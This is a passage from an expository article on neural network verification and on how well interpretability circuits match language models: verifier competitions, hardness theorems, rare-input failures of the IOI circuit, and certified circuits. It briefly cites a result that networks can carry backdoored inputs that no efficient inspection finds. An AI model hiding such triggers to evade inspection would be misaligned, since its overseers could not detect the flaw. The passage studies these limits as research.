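One set of problems involves classifying text, including whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers rewrote each sentence in many ways and used a language model to turn the versions into vectors of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained those vectors and asked whether a small classifier, with 128 hidden units, gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples, which are points in the box that the classifier gets wrong.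 The proofs do not cover the language model that produced the vectors, or rewordings whose vectors fall outside the box.

For more than a third of the problems that α,β-CROWN solved in the main track, it found a counterexample showing that the property was false. The designers of these problem sets chose the mix of true and false properties, so this fraction doesn't estimate how often networks in general are unsafe. But an attempt to prove a property sometimes fails because the property is false, and then no amount of understanding would help prove it.

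Verifiers can have bugs that produce wrong answers. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. One set of problems contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard searches, to catch tools that claim false proofs. Across the main track, Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. Many tools also assume the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round at every step, so an output very close to a limit may cross it on one machine and not on another.

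The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would make it less important who or what wrote the tool. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, is largely the work of an AI coding assistant that two researchers directed over two months.

### What transformers add

A transformer contains calculations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Attention uses softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, giving positive weights that add up to 1. Normalisation subtracts the average from a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains that a solver that handles ReLU networks exactly cannot encode these exponentials and divisions, because they lie outside linear arithmetic. For an ordinary transformer, the solver has to switch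 to bound propagation, which may fail to prove a true claim.

Softmax causes another form of the x − x problem. Suppose an attention head looks at two tokens, each with a score between 0 and 1. Each attention weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens carry the value 10, the head outputs exactly 10, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as unrelated and puts the output between 5.4 and 14.6. To avoid this, the tool has to track the constraint that the weights add up to 1.

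Normalisation is awkward because the tool may have to allow for a standard deviation close to zero, and dividing by a tiny number gives enormous bounds. But here too a little structure helps. After normalisation, and before the layer applies its own trained scaling, the d entries of a vector have an average of zero and their squares add up to at most d. If one entry is a, the others must add up to −a, and their squares then add up to at least a²/(d − 1). So

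a² + a²/(d − 1) ≤ d, and therefore |a| ≤ √(d − 1)

GPT-2 small uses vectors of 768 numbers whose squares average about 1, so no entry can exceed 27.7 in size, whatever the prompt. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this fact to stop bounds from growing without limit as they pass through the layers. The guarantee takes only three lines to prove, but it is loose because a typical entry is far smaller than 27.7.

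Tokens cause a different problem because a prompt, unlike an image, can change only by whole tokens, and replacing one token can move its vector a long way. Verification tools work with continuous regions, so researchers use a region that contains the vectors of all the permitted replacements. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with the synonyms of each word, which covers every combination of synonyms without listing them. Nearly all the points in such a region correspond to no word. If the network misbehaves only at such points, the tool cannot prove a property that holds for every real sentence.

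Long prompts multiply the work. In GPT-2, each attention head compares every token with itself and all earlier tokens. For 1,024 tokens, that makes 524,800 scores per head and about 76 million across the 144 heads. Each score comes from multiplying uncertain numbers together, another operation that straight lines fit badly. All this work covers only the next token. A guarantee about a whole answer would have to follow the model through a separate run for each token it produces, with its earlier outputs included in the input.

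The transformers in the competition avoid most of these difficulties. They classify small images and have two or three layers with three attention heads each. GPT-2 small has over 1,500 times as many weights. Their designers replaced the usual normalisation with a kind that is easier to verify. The transformers label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the properties to be verified cover only changes of at most 1/255 in each colour value.

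So far, researchers have verified only parts of language models. Ladner and Althoff, who bound the error of replacement networks, treat the layers of GPT-2 one at a time, with a new region for each layer, because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks a circuit at the scale of GPT-2, but only on an explicit list of prompts, one by one. Several other papers from 2026 aim at tighter bounds, including *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, *Vertex-Softmax* and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. They may well extend what can be verified, but verifying a large language model on all its prompts is still many orders of magnitude away.

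### Why there may be no short proof

The obstacles may not all be engineering problems, because some theorems suggest that no method can work well on every network.

The main idea is that a network can contain a puzzle. Take a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", where each letter is either true or false, and ask whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. With three terms in each condition, this is the 3-SAT problem. No known method solves all such puzzles quickly. To turn one into a network, write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

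ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the condition "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. Add up one such unit for each condition, and the total is 0 exactly when every condition holds. The inputs might also be fractions, so we need a second output to detect them. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the sum of these over all the letters will do.

The property "the two outputs are never both 0" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 letters each. Four tools solved all of them in 2026, which shows that moderate sizes are manageable.

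*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of argument and concluded that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer.

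This also bears on whether a network's safety has a short proof, which matters more for interpretability than the running time of any tool. If a bad input exists, the input itself is a short proof, which anyone can check by running the network once. There is no obvious short proof that no bad input exists. We could list all the inputs or all the cases, but the list may be exponentially long. If every safe network had a short proof of its safety, every unsolvable 3-SAT puzzle would also have a short proof that it is unsolvable. Most complexity theorists believe that some of these puzzles have no such proof, though nobody has shown it. This conjecture is called NP ≠ coNP.

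If NP ≠ coNP, some safe ReLU networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system. This limits understanding as much as it limits brute force, because an explanation that was short, quick to check and strong enough to establish safety would itself be a short proof. So we should not expect a general method that turns every safe network into an intelligible one.

The theorems for transformers are stronger. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange consider the problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts any input. They prove that this problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve it in every case, for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study, which can read inputs of any length and compute with unlimited precision. Some versions of the problem are decidable when the transformer uses fixed-precision numbers, as real computers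 do, but they are still extremely hard. Some are NEXPTIME-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve every case, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

The problem is decidable for a real language model simply because the model accepts a limited number of tokens, so a program could in principle try every prompt. With a fixed length limit, a bad prompt is again a short proof that the model can fail, and the difficulty is again in showing that no such prompt exists.

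Finding explanations is also hard. One example is finding the smallest circuit that agrees with a network on every input. There are exponentially many candidates, and checking even one means ruling out any input on which it and the network disagree, which is itself a verification problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies many problems of this type for multi-layer perceptrons and proves that many of them are intractable, often even when an approximate answer is enough.

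They also find more modest tasks that are feasible, such as searching for a faithful circuit with at least one component it cannot do without. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that the number of faithfulness tests this search needs grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so a million components would take around 20. But the resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary components. And if faithfulness has to hold throughout a region, each test is itself a verification problem.

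### Networks that people actually train

These theorems are about the worst case. NP-completeness means that, if the usual conjectures hold, every method is slow on some networks, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular network is one of them. The proofs construct hard networks by encoding logic puzzles in them, which developers don't train networks to do. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, yet programs routinely solve large practical instances of it because these tend to have structure that the programs can exploit. The collision-avoidance networks also turned out to be much easier to verify than the first attempts suggested.

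On the other hand, ordinary training gives no reason to expect short proofs. It rewards correct outputs on the training data, and a network scores just as well whether it produces them with a clean algorithm or through thousands of small effects that happen to cancel. We don't know how hard typical trained networks are to verify. We can't learn this from the theorems, and the experience with verifiers comes from networks that are small, have few inputs or were checked only for local properties.

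The worst case matters more if someone is trying to cause it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can have bad inputs that no efficient inspection will find. A company that deploys a network from a source it does not trust therefore cannot rely on inspection alone, however good its tools are, though a company that controls its own training is in a better position.

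Such a company can also train the network to be verifiable, usually through certified training. The developer calculates interval bounds around each training example and penalises the network whenever the bounds allow a wrong answer. Training then favours weights for which even crude bounds are fairly tight. This gets around the hardness theorems because the developer no longer needs a method that works on every network, only one network that performs its task and has a short proof.

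The method works, but it reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six classifiers that one of the competition's organisers trained in this way. For CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, the narrower of two networks labels 83.5% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of test images that the label is correct and stays the same under all such changes. With changes of up to 8/255, these figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but have almost no provable robustness.

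A wider version of the first network is more accurate, at 85.4%, but has proofs for only 60.3% of the images. The lower proof rate may be due more to the verifier than to the network. α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds for 14.3% of the images on the wider network, compared with 6.6% on the narrower one. If all the unfinished properties were true, the wider network would be slightly ahead, with 74.6% against 72.6%. Extra size can therefore make true properties harder to prove, even in networks trained for verifiability.

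It is unclear how much of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a theoretical result that any function a network can approximate can also be approximated by a network that intervals alone can verify. However, the known construction is likely to need a network whose size grows exponentially with the size of the input domain. That may be practical for a controller with two inputs, but it isn't for a model that reads text, and nobody yet knows whether training can find a much smaller network.

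## How circuit explanations fail on rare inputs

Verification tools cannot yet handle a whole language model. A circuit might provide the structure for a shorter proof, but only if it matches the model on both typical and rare inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which three well-known circuits match the full model least closely.

### Three circuits and a million pairs

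Each circuit completes a particular kind of text. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is the one Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary and John example. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any two-digit number above 94 is correct. The docstring circuit belongs to a transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model is given a Python function and the start of its docstring, a comment that describes the function's parameters one by one, and has to predict the name of the next parameter.

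Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat a circuit as a set of connections between components. To run it on a clean input x, they use resample ablation with a corrupted input x̃, which follows a similar template but has different names, years or parameters. If the connection from component A to component B is outside the circuit, B receives A's output on x̃ instead of its output on x. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so the program can make this swap by subtracting A(x) from B's input and adding A(x̃). The same head can pass its real output to one component and a substitute to another.

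They then compare the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each possible next token t, using the KL divergence:

D = Σ M(t) ln(M(t)/C(t)), summed over all tokens t

D is 0 if the model and the circuit agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. If the model is certain of one token, the circuit gives that token a probability of e^(−D), which is 55% when D is 0.59, 0.6% when D is 5.15, and about one in 2.3 million when D is 14.64.

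For the main experiment, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs for each task and tested every combination, giving a million mixed pairs. They also tested a million matched pairs, following the more restrictive pairing in the original datasets. In a matched IOI pair, for example, both sentences mention the same object and place, and only the names differ.

| Circuit | Mixed pairs, mean | Mixed pairs, maximum | Matched pairs, mean | Matched pairs, 99th percentile | Matched pairs, maximum |
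|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

Mixing raises the mean almost ninefold for IOI and 26-fold for greater-than, so the mixed figures show a poor match even on average, not just on rare inputs. The matched figures are closer to what we would see if a circuit matched well on average and badly on rare inputs, at least for IOI, where the maximum is 15 times the mean.

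Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed pairs by arguing that Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the object or the place, so changing them shouldn't matter. This seems fair as a test of the explanation, but the KL divergence also tests more than Wang and colleagues claimed for the circuit. They measured how much higher it scored the right name than the wrong one, whereas the KL divergence counts every token. In the worst mixed pair, the clean sentence ends with Sean giving a basketball to someone, and the model's top prediction is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them". That would be a natural ending for the corrupted sentence, in which Daniel gives a drink to Samuel and Adam, so the components outside the circuit seem to be supplying the answer to the wrong sentence. The circuit might still score "Tiffany" above "Sean", which is the comparison Wang and colleagues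 measured.

The failures on matched pairs are harder to excuse. In one, the clean sentence says that Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house and that Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob" with great confidence. In all ten of the worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit's first choice is the giver, which is also wrong by Wang and colleagues' measure.

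### What the worst inputs have in common

The IOI sentences use only eight objects: a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack. Six of the ten worst mixed pairs have a kiss or a necklace in the clean sentence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso checked this pattern by grouping the whole sample by object and place, and found that results were especially bad for romantic objects at the high percentiles. The other four pairs, including the very worst, involve a basketball.

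They guess that some components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when a romantic object appears, but they have not identified these components. If they are right, this is a harmless example of a problem that could matter a great deal for safety. A circuit chosen for its average performance can easily leave out a component that does nothing on most prompts, because that component contributes little to the average.

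In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs share a single corrupted input, a function called "image" with "file" among its parameters. In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", although the clean function has no such parameter. This again suggests that components outside the circuit strongly influence the answer. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found no pattern across the whole docstring sample that they could confirm statistically.

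The greater-than circuit does much better. Its first choice matches the model's even in its ten worst mixed pairs. These pairs combine a clean year such as 1694, which leaves only five correct endings, with a corrupted year such as 1601, which leaves 98. They are predictably the hardest pairs. If the model spread its probability evenly over the five endings and the circuit over the 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. The observed maximum is 5.31, so this account explains which pairs are worst better than it explains how large their divergence is.

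### What a sample can prove about the tail

A maximum over a million pairs is only the worst case in that sample. To say something about unseen pairs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a theorem about percentiles. Take n independent measurements of the error, sort them from smallest to largest, and pick the one in position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up and ε is some slack. The probability that this value is at least as large as the true p-th percentile is

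F(k − 1; n, p)

where F(j; n, p) is the probability of getting at most j heads from n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The proof is short. Each measurement has probability p of falling below the true percentile, like a coin landing heads. The chosen value is too low only if at least k measurements fall below it.

Suppose we want an upper bound on the 95th percentile, with slack 0.01 and 95% confidence. The theorem requires 1,282 samples, and the bound is the 1,231st smallest value. On average, about 1,218 of the samples will fall below the true 95th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 8. The bound fails only if at least 1,231 fall below it, which happens about 5% of the time. With slack 0.04, 59 samples are enough, but the bound is then the largest of the 59, so it will usually be looser.

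This tail bound does not limit how large the errors are in the remaining 5% of cases. In the example, the sample contains 52 values at or above the bound. The bound would still hold if every error above the true 95th percentile were a thousand times larger. Choosing a higher percentile shrinks the unexamined part of the distribution but does not remove it. For matched IOI pairs, the divergence is 3.85 at the 99.9th percentile, 5.34 at the 99.99th and 8.83 at the maximum, so it is still rising steeply at the largest sampled values.

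The theorem also requires independent samples, and the mixed pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with slack 0.01. The matched pairs are independent, and a million of them give 98.9% confidence with slack 0.0005.

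Even then, the bound covers only the distribution that produced the sample, which has eight objects and fixed templates. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb, a question that can't be answered from any percentile of the existing data.

### The same task in other words

A task usually includes far more sentences than the dataset used to find its circuit, and the circuit may not work on the rest. In Rai and colleagues' tests, fewer than a third of the pairs of task variants had circuits that carried over in both directions. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, offer the explanation that circuits depend on the prompt's template. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small has to choose a singular or plural verb. The prompts' templates fell into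 two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studies the same issue for IOI with 30 combinations of wording and name order, and Wu and colleagues cite it as independent evidence for their explanation.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways. In one example, they used a circuit from one prompt to try to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

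A circuit can also keep working on new wordings for the wrong reason. In Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 small discards the name that occurs twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. Discarding repeated names would then leave no answer, but the model still prefers Mary to John with a probability of about 89%. The circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, with an average margin of 2.72 against 2.12. When the prompt mentions Mary a third time, the margins are 3.17 and 1.23. The faithfulness score, which should be 1, rises from 0.90 on ordinary sentences to 1.29 and 2.59 on these two variants.

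Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which cuts off the heads that detect repetition from every name except the second "John". That name is always the wrong answer, and the circuit suppresses it every time, whereas the full model has to distinguish between two repeated names. However, new circuits for the two variants still contained all the original heads, and their connections overlapped with the original circuit's by 92% and 85%. Researchers can therefore identify the right components but misunderstand how the model uses them.

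Averages can hide disagreement between the circuit and the model even on the original wording. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that the IOI circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu and colleagues think this kind of variation is largely benign. The faithfulness score divides the circuit's effect by the model's, so if the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 21, although the two differ by only 0.2. They found that the most extreme scores tend to occur when the model's effect is close to zero. This is a good reason to distrust extreme ratios, but it doesn't apply to the KL divergence, which has no such denominator, or to prompts where the circuit confidently predicts the giver's name.

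A model's mistakes are another kind of rare case, and for safety they are the cases we most want to predict. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether the IOI circuit explains the mistakes of GPT-2 small, which chose the wrong name on 640 of 60,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 98.9% of these prompts but explain none of its mistakes.

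### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Explanations of other kinds have the same weakness. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. They then simplified the vectors that the second attention layer compares, keeping only the directions along which those vectors varied most over 1,000 training sequences. Researchers often do this to make attention easier to interpret. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect.

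Another simplification made each position attend only to its highest-scoring token. It matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the real model handles deep nesting. A simplified model can do better or worse than the original on new inputs, so we cannot correct for the difference by assuming it always errs in the same direction.

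Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The researchers found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, so unfamiliar inputs do not always reduce agreement.

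A likely cause is that the simplification keeps whatever varies most on familiar inputs. In the bracket models, it kept whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost the finer distinctions that the model needed on harder sequences. Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one part at a time, so the size of the effect in a large model is uncertain. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff report that the worst-case error of replacement networks grows in later layers, and that attacks confirm this.

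### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even perfect agreement on the tested inputs does not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of their units as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

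They also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and searching the network for each one. They found both, in 159 places altogether, and all of these passed the standard causal test, in which changing a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding units in the network has the same effect on the output. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so large models with many tasks may be less ambiguous than these small networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to language models, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

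Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They trained one subnetwork to perform IOI, then another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Alone, each ranks the right name above the wrong one on 100% of the test prompts. But removing either one drops the rest of the model to about 46%, roughly chance, even though over 90% of the other subnetwork remains. A subnetwork's behaviour in isolation is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour when the rest of the model is running.

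A circuit can also combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as circuits found for each task separately. Those separate circuits each failed on the other task, scoring 0.12 and −0.17. The researchers knew they had mixed two tasks, but if a model used two mechanisms for what people regard as one task, researchers could not tell from a high score.

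Having more than one explanation of a model does not necessarily undermine guarantees. If two explanations both provably match the model on every input in a domain, either can be used to prove something about its outputs there. Multiple explanations become a problem when researchers extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones, because two circuits that agree on every test may disagree elsewhere, and researchers cannot tell from the tests which one to trust.

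*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows that ruling out rare failures by testing examples can take impractically many examples. Its circuits are networks of simple threshold units, not parts of a language model. Suppose each input contains a string of n bits. For every possible value of the string, there is a network that computes the right function on all other inputs but accepts every input containing that value. Each example rules out at most one of these 2ⁿ networks, so when n is 50, ruling out all of them takes about 10¹⁵ examples. The theorem doesn't show that training produces such networks.

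### What a task-specific circuit can establish

When a circuit passes its tests, researchers know that certain components are sufficient to reproduce a behaviour on the tested inputs, given a stated ablation and measure. This helps them decide where to look when the behaviour goes wrong, and with enough independent samples they can put a tail bound on the circuit's error.

A circuit explanation does not show how the model behaves outside the task studied. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small does not explain how the model responds to a request for medical advice. A circuit explanation also does not rule out other mechanisms for the same task, since one could be inactive on every sampled input. For example, a circuit that explains how a model refuses dangerous requests in familiar wording does not show that the model would refuse them in every wording.

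Many interpretability researchers would reply that nobody intended circuits as certificates. Nainani and colleagues describe a circuit as a "formal hypothesis" about how the model solves a problem, which researchers should probe to find out where it holds. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) similarly acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, which requires performance to stay the same when a neuron's value changes in any way the explanation treats as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues say that their results do not invalidate circuit discovery, since each circuit may still be one valid account among several. *Query Circuits* (2025) narrows the hypothesis to the circuit behind a model's answer to one prompt, which avoids averaging over a task but covers only that prompt.

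This reply seems right about the science. When a hypothesis fails on sentences that mention kisses and necklaces, researchers learn which sentences to study next. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose using worst-case errors to find circuits as well as to test them, though they leave the experiment to future work. Some evidence from image models suggests that stricter selection helps. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits with proved stability generally changed less than ordinary ones when researchers searched for them again on unfamiliar kinds of image.

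A guarantee on all inputs requires either a proven limit on how far the circuit can differ from the model on any input in the domain, or an argument like Gross and colleagues' pessimal ablation, which assumes the worst about everything the circuit leaves out. Better hypotheses are not enough, because a search for bad inputs can always miss some.

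## Certifying that an explanation matches the model

A verifier covers a whole region of inputs at once, unlike a search for bad inputs. To test an explanation, researchers can give the verifier the difference between the explanation and the model, treated as a network of its own. If the verifier proves that the difference stays within δ throughout the region, the explanation is faithful to within δ on every input there.

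For example, the limiter described earlier outputs y = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1). A researcher who runs it on many values of x between −1 and 1 will see that h₂ is always 0, and may conclude that the circuit C(x) = h₁ explains it. The circuit matches the limiter exactly on that range, but it is wrong by up to 0.2 if x can reach 1.2, and by up to 2 if x can reach 3.

To prove the limit of 0.2, the verifier has to analyze the limiter and the circuit together. For x between −1 and 1.2, the limiter's output lies between 0 and 1, and the circuit's lies between 0 and 1.2. Taken separately, these ranges allow a gap of 1.2. But if both networks receive the same x, the verifier can split the problem into two cases. When x is negative, both outputs are 0. Otherwise h₁ equals x in both networks and cancels out, leaving only h₂, which is at most 0.2.

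### Circuits that hold throughout a region

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan apply this idea to image models. They join the full model and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input (a "siamese encoding") and pass it to the verifier α,β-CROWN. They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within δ of the model's for every input in small regions around a few chosen images. In these experiments, they zero-ablate the components outside the circuit.

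The verifier only checks a circuit that someone proposes, so Hadad and colleagues also need a way to find one. Their main method is a greedy search that starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, from the last layers to the first. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the circuit would stay within δ without it. For comparison, they ran the same search with a much weaker test that checked the gap only on the chosen images. Both versions used three images per circuit.

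The tasks were to recognise small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and to guide a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and image filters for the other tasks.

| Task | Components in network | Kept by sampled search | Sampled circuits that were robust | Kept by certified search | Time for certified search |
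|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampled search took less than a second on average. The certified circuits were all necessarily robust, because the search drops a component only with a proof. Most of the sampled circuits matched the model on their own three images but exceeded the limit on at least one nearby input.

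Some of these failures may be marginal. The sampled search keeps removing components while the gap stays within δ, so it may stop with a gap just below δ, which a slight change to an image can then push above δ. Three images is also a very weak test. A search that checked a few hundred random variations of each image might well have done better, although it still would not have given a proof.

The two kinds of circuit share most of their components. On MNIST, an average of 4.1 neurons appeared only in the certified circuit and 0.8 only in the sampled one. In one CIFAR-10 example, a photograph of a bird, the certified circuit kept an extra filter in the first layer. No other filter kept in that layer responded positively to the area below the bird, where an attack had concentrated its changes. This resembles the problem with kisses and necklaces, in which a component looks unnecessary until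 the model receives an input that requires it.

The regions are small. Each pixel can change by up to 0.01 for MNIST and up to 0.001 for traffic signs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, so the region around a traffic sign image contains no other image that such a file could store.

Larger regions make the circuits less useful as explanations. When Hadad and colleagues let each MNIST pixel change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuits grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, out of 31. On TaxiNet, doubling the radius to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 filters out of 8. A circuit that contains the whole network matches it trivially, without explaining how it works. Some neurons may have stayed in the circuits only because the verifier ran out of time. It had a limit of 45 seconds for splitting each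 problem into cases, and the MNIST searches took about 55 seconds per neuron at the larger radius, compared with 20 at the smaller one.

### Replacement values and smaller circuits

Setting the removed components to 0 or to their averages is arbitrary, so Hadad and colleagues define a second property. A circuit is patching-robust if, for a fixed image, its output stays within δ of the model's when the removed components take the values they would have on any input in a region. To check this, they run the full model on the varying input and feed its values for the removed components into the circuit, which runs on the fixed image. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed in 33% to 63% of cases. The certified circuits always passed, but on CIFAR-10 they kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, and each took about an hour and a half to find.

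People find smaller circuits easier to understand, but greedy search can miss them. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with three units, v₁ = ReLU(x), v₂ = ReLU(x) and v₃ = x, whose output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃. For x between 0 and 1, the first two units cancel and the output is x. Removing any single unit changes the output, so greedy search, which removes one unit at a time, keeps all three, even though v₃ alone gives the same output.

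Greedy search can miss a smaller faithful circuit inside the one it returns because faithfulness here is not monotonic, so adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the example, v₃ alone is faithful, but v₃ and v₁ together are not. If faithfulness were monotonic, greedy search could not miss such a circuit. Suppose the search kept a component because removing that component made the circuit at that stage unfaithful. Any smaller faithful circuit without the component would be part of this unfaithful circuit. But under monotonicity, adding the other components to the smaller circuit would keep it faithful, so the larger circuit could not have been unfaithful.

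Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic when a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, provided two conditions hold. The replacement values must come from a region that includes the input region, and any combination of values that components take on separate inputs must also occur on a single input. The second condition is demanding, and even the limiter violates it. Its h₁ is 0 only when x is 0 or less and its h₂ is positive only when x is above 1, so no single input produces both. The proof also seems to assume that components inside the circuit keep their full-model values, whereas a component that reads from an altered one would normally change too. The claim that these circuits are minimal is therefore less secure than the claim that they are faithful, which the verifier checks directly.

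Even if a circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit, a different faithful circuit may be smaller. To check for this, Hadad and colleagues search for small sets of components that can't all be removed from the model without losing faithfulness. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each set, which gives a lower limit on its size. On MNIST, some of the greedy circuits matched this limit, so no smaller faithful circuit was possible. The search needed thousands of calls to the verifier for each image.

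One run produced an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from their results. The replacement values in that experiment came from images almost identical to the original, so the removed components were probably still supplying the answer. A patching certificate over a small region shows that small variations in the removed components don't matter, but the components themselves may matter a great deal.

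### From a matching circuit to a safe model

Suppose we have a certified circuit, and want to use it to prove something about the model. Let a be the acceptable answer, let b be any other answer, and write Cₐ(z) and Mₐ(z) for the logits that the circuit and the model give to a on the input z. We need to know two things about every z in the region:

- The circuit prefers a to every other answer by at least m, so Cₐ(z) − C_b(z) ≥ m.
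- Every logit of the circuit is within δ of the model's.

In the worst case, the model's logit for a is lower than the circuit's by δ, and its logit for b is higher by δ. So

Mₐ(z) − M_b(z) ≥ (Cₐ(z) − δ) − (C_b(z) + δ) ≥ m − 2δ

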